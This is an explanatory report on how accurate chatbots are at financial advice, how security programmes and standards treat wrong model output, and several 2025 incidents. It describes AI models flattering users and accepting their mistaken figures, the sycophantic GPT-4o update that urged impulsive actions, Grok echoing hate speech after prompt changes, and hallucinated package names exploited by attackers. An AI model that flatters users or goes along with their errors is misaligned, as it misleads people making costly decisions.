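Even Claude Opus 5 failed 67 per cent of the hard questions. Free models failed 63 per cent of all questions and paid ones 49 per cent. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that draws on the Financial Times, reports that newer models generally did better than older ones. All four developers in the table have since released newer models, so the 57 per cent failure rate is probably too high for the best current ones.

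### Tests by Which?

Which? sells money guidance to its members, but it has no advice software to promote. In its 2025 test, it asked six tools 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes giving proper warnings. The 2026 test had 15 questions, all about personal finance, and used similar criteria.

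| Tool | 2025, mixed subjects | 2026, money only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested |

These are marks out of 100, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the answers were wrong. Which? might deduct a few marks from an answer that omits one deadline, while Saturn might fail it outright.

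Perplexity dropped from first place to joint last. It may be weak on money questions, but 15 questions are too few for a reliable ranking. Google objected to the small sample, and OpenAI said its own tests with web search on gave different results.

The individual mistakes are more useful than the ranking. ChatGPT invented a savings product and sent a user to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Several answers about investing didn't mention that people should expect to hold shares for at least five years.

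When a British user asked about travel insurance for an existing medical condition, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. That is an American practice, and British insurers usually ask about at least the past two to five years. The chatbots did well on simpler subjects, such as how equity release works, where the facts are easy to find online and much the same for everyone.

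Such scores go out of date quickly. VICE reported on an older test that put 12 finance questions to four chatbots. The best, ChatGPT-4o, scored 5, but few people would now choose any of the four.

### What a recommendation depends on

Researchers test whether a chatbot tailors its advice to the client by varying the client's details and measuring how the recommendation changes, because marking answers one by one can't show this.

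Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients and asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each a portfolio from 20 investment products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed. If s_j is the weight of detail j, and all the weights add up to one, the concentration is

FC = Σ_j s_j²

The concentration equals 1 if a single detail about the client determines the recommendation, and 1/k if k details count equally. In GPT-4o's stock recommendations, the client's stated risk tolerance had 88 per cent of the weight, so the concentration was about 0.78. For GPT-5.4, risk tolerance had 55 per cent of the weight. Income had very little weight in most models. When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web, the models diversified the portfolios more, but most also made them more alike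 from client to client.

Ross and Lo argue that a portfolio shouldn't depend mainly on one answer, because that answer covers a client's willingness to take risk and omits their capacity to take it. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. They cite earlier work by Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same pattern but considered it broadly appropriate, since investment theory gives attitude to risk a large role. The invented clients are also unusual, because Ross and Lo varied age, income and savings almost independently, whereas real 25-year-olds rarely have millions in savings.

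Relying so heavily on stated risk tolerance is more of a problem because people's answers change. In a panel of American households asked about their risk tolerance in 2007 and again in 2009, 41 per cent chose a different answer the second time. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, what share of financial assets each of 800 of these households should hold in stocks. They asked about each household twice, once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and kept everything else the same.

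Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models stayed about as sensitive to the risk answer with three other prompt wordings, such as one telling the model to act in the client's best interest.

Some movement is right, because an adviser should respond when a client becomes more cautious. But part of any answer is mood or chance, so an adviser should discount it. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula for how far:

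λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ = 0.47 is the correlation between the two answers, and R² = 0.21 is the share of the variation that facts such as age and income explain. This gives λ = 0.33. If a client's answer moves by one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should move by a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far.

That result is less certain than the swings themselves, because it counts every change of answer as noise, and the 2008 financial crisis must have changed some people's minds. If the true reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still overreact by 30 to 50 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by roughly the right amount.

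The researchers also tested remedies. When they told the models that answers to the risk question are unreliable, the average share of stocks recommended to clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4 to 22 per cent, which overrides what those clients had said. A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the adviser asked why the answer had changed, and the client said the change was either a mistake or deliberate. When the client said it was a mistake, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully to deliberate changes. Real clients will give vaguer replies, but suitability already requires human advisers to ask first.

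### Agreeing with a mistaken customer

A customer's question can itself contain a mistake. ChatGPT and Copilot both accepted the false £25,000 ISA allowance in the 2025 Which? test. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to go along with its user.

*The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested how models respond on financial tasks when a user disputes a correct answer. The models sometimes gave way, but their performance fell only slightly or modestly. This is reassuring for a customer who argues with the chatbot about a fee, but less relevant to the ISA question, where the customer includes the wrong figure in the request and doesn't dispute an answer.

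*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied how talking to a model affected people's choices across a broad set of decisions. The model flattered its users, but talking to it made their choices more accurate on average where a correct answer existed. It also made them more confident. Extra confidence helps someone who has reached the right answer, but it could hurt a saver who is about to put £25,000 into an ISA, which is over the £20,000 annual limit.

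### Compared with human advisers

Saturn's pass rate would be easier to interpret if it could be compared with the scores of human advisers who answered the same questions in a single reply. Research on human advice suggests that they would make mistakes too. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which professional advice was often expensive and sometimes poor, and some advisers had conflicts of interest or committed misconduct.

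Their own study is the most favourable to chatbots. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing, then simulated people who sent such prompts to GPT-5.2 every year of their adult lives and followed its advice. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by 30. Nearly all invested in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced their share of stocks after 45. Judged by standard economic theory, this would improve on what most respondents actually do.

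The advice also had consistent weaknesses. GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts to people who had lost their jobs, even when they had enough savings, and it let portfolios drift as markets moved. It recommended more stocks when an otherwise identical prompt included the label "I am a man". That effect accounted for about a third of the gap between men and women in recommended stock funds, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. A customer can't tell whether the difference in advice reflects a reasonable guess about circumstances or a prejudice.

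These results are compatible with Saturn's. A chatbot can give sound general guidance, such as to save more and diversify, and still get a pension tax limit wrong. The simulation covered saving and investing, where broad principles help a lot, while Saturn's hard questions depended on exact rules. The simulation also left out borrowing, so it couldn't have revealed the bad advice about rent arrears.

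Fewer studies compare chatbots directly with human advisers. Bakshi and colleagues cite one by Rumpf and colleagues, in which one model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as the advice of professional and lay advisers. The human advice may not have been better, though. Other research has found that human advisers often recommend similar portfolios to quite different clients, and advice that is tailored too little can be as unsuitable as advice that gives too much weight to one answer.

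In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures, including how well it fitted the person's situation, and thought the AI advice more likely to mislead someone who knew little about money. The differences on these points were small to moderate. They reflect how advice comes across, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, gave AI advisers different personalities and found that people could place more trust in the one that gave worse advice.

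### Whether people act on the answers

A wrong answer costs customers money only if they act on it. There is good evidence that people consult chatbots about money, but less about what they do with the answers. WNYC reports a survey of 4,000 Americans in which 40 per cent had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. Euronews (2025) describes a survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries in which nearly one in five used AI tools to make or adjust decisions about their portfolios.

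The consultancy the lang cat estimates that about 382,000 UK adults without a financial adviser have used AI to help make decisions about £47.4 billion in total, or about £124,000 each (Brown, 2026, *AI becomes one of UK's leading 'advisers' with £47.4bn under influence*). Saturn sponsored the study, which surveyed just over 2,000 people. If they represent the UK's roughly 55 million adults, 382,000 corresponds to only about 14 respondents, so the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Using AI to "help make" a decision also covers everything from checking a definition to following a recommendation.

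Some people evidently follow a chatbot's suggestions. Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell says advisers have heard from clients who received odd suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether they had already done any damage. Others use chatbots more cautiously. Fortune (2026) quotes a McKinsey consultant who says many people consult AI before they meet their human adviser. An adviser who hears the chatbot's suggestion before the client acts on it can correct it.

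### A fallible answer or none

Only about 9 per cent of UK adults take regulated financial advice, according to 金融界, so most people have no adviser to correct mistakes. Saturn aims to bring the price of advice down to £800, which would still take 40 per cent of the savings of the man with £2,000. Taha Choukhmane points out in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that many of the people who would benefit most from advice have little money to pay for it.

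*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports that, among adults who had looked for financial guidance in the previous year, 73 per cent had researched online, 35 per cent had asked family and 32 per cent had consulted a professional. The usual alternative to a chatbot is therefore not a professional, and a chatbot that is right most of the time may well be better than an old forum post or a confident relative.

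Whether a chatbot's advice is better than none depends on how much a mistake costs compared with what a correct answer is worth, as does the confidence threshold in a test. For a budgeting tip that might save £100 or waste £20, following the chatbot pays on average if it is right more than 17 per cent of the time, which almost any chatbot will be. For a pension decision that might save £500 in tax or trigger a £17,500 charge, it has to be right more than 97 per cent of the time. In line with this reasoning, MIT CSAIL reports that Andrew Lo recommends using AI to frame questions, explore options and prepare for a meeting with an adviser, but not acting directly on its answers.

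People who can't afford the meeting still have a problem. They are also the most likely to use free models, which failed more often in Saturn's test. The wrong answers sounded as authoritative as the right ones. The man with rent arrears could get free debt advice from a British charity, and the chatbot could have told him to call one before he paid the card.

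## Cases on the border, and how security programmes class them

Suppose a security researcher finds that a popular chatbot misstates how much of a pension people can withdraw tax-free, and reports this to the model's developer. Many large technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The bounty rules are a good guide to what security staff regard as their job, because the company has to pay for the reports it accepts.

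### What bug bounties pay for

In its October 2023 criteria for generative AI products, Google excluded "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content" that people generate in their own session, and explicitly named hallucinations. The researcher could report the pension answer to Google through a separate channel but wouldn't get a reward.

The restriction to a person's own session reflects Google's view that it should pay when one person harms another, for example by planting hidden instructions that change a victim's account. A researcher who asks about pensions and gets a false answer has misled only herself. If a saver asks the same question in good faith and loses money, the criteria still don't cover her loss, because nobody attacked her.

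In October 2025 Google replaced these rules with a dedicated AI programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward scheme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Prompt injection on its own is out of scope, but an injection that achieves one of the effects the programme lists can presumably still qualify. Two Google managers admitted that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

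OpenAI's 2024 rules gave a fuller reason for its own exclusion, saying that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This is convincing for the pension answer. When a model draws the wrong token one time in five, there is no line of code for an engineer to patch, as there would be with a hole in a login page.

The same rules excluded hallucinations, such as output that looks like leaked secrets or the results of running code but is made up. A researcher could easily mistake an invented password for a leaked one, so OpenAI was apparently trying to avoid false alarms. A broader clause excluded all other issues with the content of answers unless they had a directly verifiable security impact.

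In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for harms that aren't conventional vulnerabilities. It covers agents that attackers hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to bypass account safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a result it won't pay for.

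| Programme | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Attacks on a victim's account or data; extraction of sensitive training data; theft of a confidential model | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and factual errors in one's own session |
| Google, 2025 | Attacks on a victim's account or data; leaks; model theft; persistent denial of service | Jailbreaks, prompt injection as such, alignment and other content issues |
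| OpenAI, 2024 rules | Security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's services | Content of prompts and answers without a verifiable security impact |
| OpenAI safety programme, 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents; proprietary leaks; evasion of account safeguards; other direct harms case by case | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |

The "case by case" entry is the researcher's best chance. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a requirement that keeps OpenAI's old objection as a condition. She can show the harm, an unexpected tax bill, but a remedy is harder to show. If every wrong answer came from one outdated web page, she could tell OpenAI which page to exclude, but if the errors were random she would have nothing specific to propose.

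Some developers pay for reports of how to make a model produce bad content, if they can define that content narrowly. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could expose weaknesses in high-risk domains. It lists no comparable scheme at xAI. A developer could also offer money for tax questions that its model gets wrong nine times in ten, but each report would reveal one error among perhaps thousands. A tax specialist who marked a random sample of answers would learn more about the error rate for less money.

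### OWASP, HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance

Other security organisations do include wrong answers. The best known is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious software risks. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the ninth entry in its 2025 list for language model applications, calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" and describes a company whose medical chatbot harms patients with poor information. The example is under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios", although OWASP says it involves no attacker.

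Misinformation, previously LLM09, is LLM07 in the August 2026 edition, where LLM09 refers to weaknesses in the databases that chatbots search for relevant text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the new definition, which covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. "Incomplete" would cover the advice to pay a credit card before rent arrears. None of the ten entries is specifically about toxicity, so a chatbot that swears at an angry customer when nobody has attacked the system has no obvious place on the list.

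Misinformation moved up because OWASP checked its experts' opinions against evidence for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners had voted misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap of any entry on the list.

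The vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Suppose the weights applied directly to the two positions, and misinformation came ninth in the vote and second in the incidents. Its combined position would be

0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

The two positions are invented, but they show how a risk can be among the most common in the records and still rank seventh.

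Incident counts are also imperfect. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to teams defending against it hard enough to keep successful attacks out of public databases. Misinformation may look common partly because fewer teams defend against it. Even so, the gap suggests that security staff underestimate misinformation.

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends eight measures:

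- retrieval of verified information from trusted sources
- further training of the model
- human oversight and cross-checking
- automatic validation of important outputs
- clear warnings about risks
- secure coding practices
- interfaces that make limitations clear
- training for users

Several of these controls go beyond anything in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. Automatic validation could stop the bank's "30 per cent" before the customer saw it. But none of the eight requires an organisation to measure how often its chatbot is wrong or to keep that rate below a limit. The list is guidance for developers, so a bank can adopt the easy measures and skip the rest.

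The 2026 edition advises developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, wants enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do" (OWASP (2026)). This approach, like the CIS guide to agents, can stop a program from wrongly paying out a pension, but it cannot stop a customer from acting on bad advice.

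HITRUST, an American organisation that sets security requirements and is best known in health care, lists confabulation as a threat to AI systems. It classes inaccurate output as an integrity issue, adopting the broad reading that ISO's wording allows. Its requirements for this threat include threat modelling, adversarial testing, an inventory of AI systems and a review of model cards, which are documents describing a model's uses and limits. The bank could learn from these measures that its model invents facts, but they wouldn't correct the pension figure.

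The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes a category for model failure or malfunctioning in its 2024 taxonomy of language model threats. That name would cover both a crashed server and an invented tax rule. The taxonomy only names threats, and the alliance keeps its controls in a separate document, the AI Controls Matrix. OWASP's 2026 edition maps all ten of its risks to that matrix and to eight other frameworks, as Invicti notes. The mapping should help a bank find existing controls faster, but it adds no new ones.

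### Grok in May and July 2025

Three incidents in 2025 show how much security controls can do about bad output. Two involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation.

In May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, such as business software. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the person bypassed xAI's code review to make it. Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made the change, but the company didn't name the employee or give a motive.

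If xAI's account is right, this was a security failure even under the narrow American definition of integrity, because somebody improperly modified the system's instructions. The model followed those instructions. The relevant controls were ordinary ones, such as limits on who can edit the prompt, a second person's approval for each change, and a log that security staff can't overlook. Testing the model's accuracy beforehand would not have helped, because the change bypassed the release process.

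The only direct evidence is the company's own statement, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming an unauthorised employee. Grok also generated replies stating that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but these add no evidence, because a language model can reproduce an explanation from its prompt or from posts on X without any information about who edited the file.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The last of these deals with content, whatever its cause. The other two make unauthorised changes harder to carry out or hide.

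Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a software update on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. This time the company did not describe the change as unauthorised. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

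xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers changed. They identified three operative passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, according to xAI, these made Grok echo hate speech already present in a thread.

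A different account puts more weight on a deliberate decision. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The antisemitic posts came after this update. Both changes may have contributed to the posts, and xAI made both itself.

The controls that would have prevented the May incident therefore do little here. A reviewer could have approved all three passages without finding a security flaw, since they reveal no secrets and give nobody extra access. Configuration management might have helped, because it requires an organisation to know which settings are in use and could have revealed the old instructions. Change management would have caught the problem only if the release test included hostile threads and somebody read Grok's replies.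 That would be a toxicity test, which neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the CIS Controls requires.

The July case also weakens OpenAI's argument that model safety issues aren't discrete bugs, because three passages in the prompt were discrete enough to find and remove. The argument holds better for errors from training than for errors from a prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the third incident, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some of those answers would count as wrong advice, and the incident involved no abuse and no intruder.

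OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

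Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and tried the model on a small number of users. The results were good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because the trial users liked it, which is weak evidence when the fault is a tendency to please people.

Much of this process was sound by the standards of information security. OpenAI reviewed, tested and approved the change, and could reverse it. It noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Incident response and change management shortened the episode but couldn't have prevented it, because no test measured what was wrong.

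At the time, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. After the incident, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, including on the basis of qualitative signals and even if trial users are happy.

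This was an important policy change because it gave output failures the same formal weight as misuse in launch decisions. But OpenAI named no threshold, and it decides for itself whether a model is good enough. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a higher AA-Omniscience hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra. That release didn't breach the commitment, since a company can weigh a problem and accept it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how bad hallucination would have to be to stop a launch.

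### Invented software packages

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a programmer asks a language model for code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist, and this ordinary hallucination can become part of an attack.

Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else. But anyone can register an unused name on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can query popular models, collect package names that they often invent, and publish malicious code under those names. A programmer who follows the model's suggestion then installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

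*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 with nearly 200,000 requests for code. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier tested 2024 models and found an average of 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. The best models have therefore improved little, while the one open model in Churilov's test has caught up with them.

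Between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent of the models' responses contained at least one invented name. At a rate of 2.7 per cent, a programmer who makes 50 requests has about a 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one invented name, if the errors are independent.

Most of those names are harmless because nobody has registered them. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, someone had registered 25 as packages within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. If models suggest the registered names as often as the rest, roughly one request in 3,400 would lead to a package that was registered after a model first suggested its name. That is rare for one programmer, but a company that makes 10,000 requests a day would see about three a day.

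The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who used one of them for a malicious package might reach customers of several developers. Churilov accidentally left a list of such names public for six months, which created a natural experiment. The published names were no more likely to be registered as packages than unpublished ones, but the study was too small to detect anything but a large increase. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

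Smaller models do worse, and the usual remedies for hallucination vary in how much they help. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that they invented about a quarter of the Python packages they named. Always choosing the most likely token reduced this to 19 per cent, and letting the models look up relevant documents reduced it to 11.5 per cent. DoLa, a method that compares the calculations in different layers of a model to favour factual tokens, raised the rate to 32 per cent.

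A security team can also reduce the danger without making the model more accurate. Under the CIS Controls, developers should use trusted third-party components (Safeguard 16.5), and a company can enforce this by allowing only packages from an approved list. Checking only that a package exists on the public registry is weaker, because the package will pass once the attacker has registered its name.

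When a model invents a package, that is a reliability failure, and it leads to a security failure if someone exploits it. HITRUST includes this kind of attack under confabulation, and OWASP uses it as an example of misinformation. Both are right to include it, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the category, because a company can keep a complete list of the packages it trusts and no bank can do the same for suitable advice.

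### Who should own output failures

The practical argument for giving output failures to the security team is that it already has a budget, on-call staff at night and an incident procedure. In the blog entry *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update to a good service outage report, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Finding the change, reversing it and explaining it worked for both kinds of fault.

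People who report a problem may also not know what caused it. In May 2025, a user who asked Grok about software and got an answer about South Africa couldn't know whether the cause was an intruder, an employee or the model. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass bounty reports to each other according to "scope and ownership". If a company tells people to sort the reports themselves, some reports will go to the wrong team or won't reach any team.

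Wrong answers may also be neglected. OWASP's practitioners, who work on language model security, ranked misinformation far below its position in the incident records. If they regard wrong answers as somebody else's concern, a bank where no other team is responsible for them may have nobody looking for them.

One argument against classing these cases as security issues is that security analysts often lack the expertise to judge them. Analysts know how to look for a stolen password, but few can tell whether a pension recommendation suits a 58-year-old with two former employers. Their tests also look for the worst case rather than the average. Some remedies conflict as well. Lin and colleagues note that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate on harmless questions.

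Their worry about diluted research effort also applies to a security team's time. If an analyst spends 45 minutes checking each of the bank's ten wrong fees a day for tampering, the checks take seven and a half hours, a full working day. Nearly all of them will find nothing, and an analyst who has found nothing for a month may miss the one wrong fee that an intruder caused.

The opposite danger is that security priorities push accuracy aside. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites this as part of a wider shift in which companies and governments treat the enforcement of a developer's own rules as evidence of safety. The paper argues that a security mechanism "contributes to safety without establishing it". A bank's security team could report that every incident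 ticket is closed while the chatbot's error rate stays at 2 per cent.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats security and safety as complementary parts of one risk framework. That is a sensible way to make sure nothing is missing, but it doesn't establish who has to act when a customer complains, and under joint ownership each team can easily end up waiting for the other.

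It would be better for the bank to send every serious report to security first, then assign each case to the team that should own it. Security preserves the logs and checks whether anyone has changed the model, its prompt or its documents without permission. If so, security keeps the case. If not, the case goes to the people responsible for pensions or loans, who set the acceptable error rate, run the accuracy tests and correct the source documents. Routine errors, such as ten wrong fees a day, should go straight to them, and security should look only at sudden changes in the pattern. This assigns most cases by remedy, one of the three tests for classing a failure, without anyone first having to settle what "integrity" means.

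The owner also needs the authority to stop a release or withdraw part of the service. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o before the launch, but the company gave more weight to good test scores and positive feedback from trial users. At the bank, a pensions specialist who finds a false tax-free limit should be able to switch off pension answers that evening, whether or not anyone has broken in.

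## Standards and tests written for model behaviour

A pensions specialist with authority to switch off the bank's pension answers still needs to know how many wrong answers are too many. Four instruments written for AI deal with outputs more directly than the security standards do, but none sets a maximum error rate. They are ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's Generative AI Profile, Article 15 of the EU AI Act, and AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from an American startup with an insurance business.

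| Instrument | Status | Who checks | Who chooses the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | An outside certification body | The organisation |
| Generative AI Profile | Voluntary guidance | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | The organisation |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law for high-risk systems | Often the provider itself, subject to national authorities | The provider |
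| AIUC-1 | Private, with certification | AIUC and an auditor it has accredited | The requirements contain no limit |

### ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation follows much the same procedure as under ISO/IEC 27001 and again sets its own risk criteria. The main difference is what counts as a risk. The risk assessment has to cover consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies", and a separate impact assessment covers what the system's use and foreseeable misuse could do to people. That wording covers an unexpected tax bill, so the bank can treat one as a risk without first settling what "integrity" means.

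Its Annex A has 38 controls, by the count of the consultancy RiskProfs. These matter most for the pension answer:

- **Impact assessment (A.5.2 to A.5.5).** The bank considers who could lose money through a wrong answer, and documents the result.
- **Verification and validation (A.6.2.4).** The bank documents how it tests the chatbot and the criteria for using those tests.
- **Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6).** The bank keeps checking the chatbot after release.
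- **Information for users (A.8.2).** The bank explains what the chatbot is for and where its limits are.

The guidance in Annex B mentions acceptable error rates as something an evaluation plan can include, but gives no figure. An auditor could object if the bank had no test plan, but would have no more basis for rejecting a lax limit than under ISO/IEC 27001. According to the lecture slides in the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, the lifecycle controls "place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined". This may be partly why the standard failed on misleading content in the 2024 comparison by McIntosh and colleagues.

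A NIST table matches the outcomes in the agency's AI framework to the controls in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For the outcome that a system is "valid and reliable", it lists controls for verification, deployment, technical documentation and information for users. The table helps a bank reuse its paperwork, but the NIST outcome is more demanding because it calls for a demonstration that the system is reliable, and a well-documented test can still have a poor result.

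ISO and IEC are also working on standards for testing. A draft of ISO/IEC 25059, listed by iTeh, sets out quality models for AI systems, and another draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives guidance on verification methods such as simulation. The most relevant project for a chatbot is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, which is still under development and covers systems that generate text from a text prompt. It treats safety as part of quality and includes red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Singapore's media regulator proposed a standard on this subject in April 2026 to make evaluations more comparable and reproducible, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment*. Comparable results would be valuable even without a pass mark, because two banks that each report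 a 2 per cent error rate today may have counted different things.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024. It describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses. Confabulation, information security, and hateful or violent content are separate risks on the list.

For confabulation, NIST suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a model's outputs before and after release. It also suggests comparing outputs with known correct answers and filtering out harmful or false content. It warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, so it would not be enough for a director to try ten questions and like the answers. The bank's 300 pension questions fit these suggestions well.

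NIST suggests one governance action that comes close to an error limit, which is to use minimum performance thresholds when deciding whether to release a system. However, the organisation chooses the thresholds and nobody certifies the result. A company can also adopt as many or as few of NIST's suggested actions as it likes.

The Profile covers wrong advice less well. The chatbot that told a man to pay his credit card before his rent arrears made no false statement, so a check for confabulation would not catch the error. NIST lists excessive reliance on AI as a risk, but that better describes the customer's mistake in trusting the advice than the chatbot's mistake in giving it.

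### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The law treats these as separate properties, as in the loan-fee example. A model that guesses £30 for a £300 fee has an accuracy problem. If it answers correctly until a customer makes a spelling mistake, the problem is robustness, which covers resilience to errors and inconsistencies. If an intruder changes the fee document, the problem is cybersecurity, which the article describes as resilience against unauthorised third parties.

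The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* has two provisions that go beyond the voluntary instruments. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare in its instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose, so the provider must decide what counts as a pass before running the test. However, the provider still chooses the threshold, and the instructions go to the company that uses the system, such as a bank, but not necessarily to that company's customers.

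These duties probably wouldn't apply to the pension chatbot, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include explaining tax rules to savers. The list does include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so Article 15 could cover a model that helps decide who gets a loan, though it normally wouldn't cover a chatbot that misstates the loan's price.

The duties for high-risk systems haven't started to apply either. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

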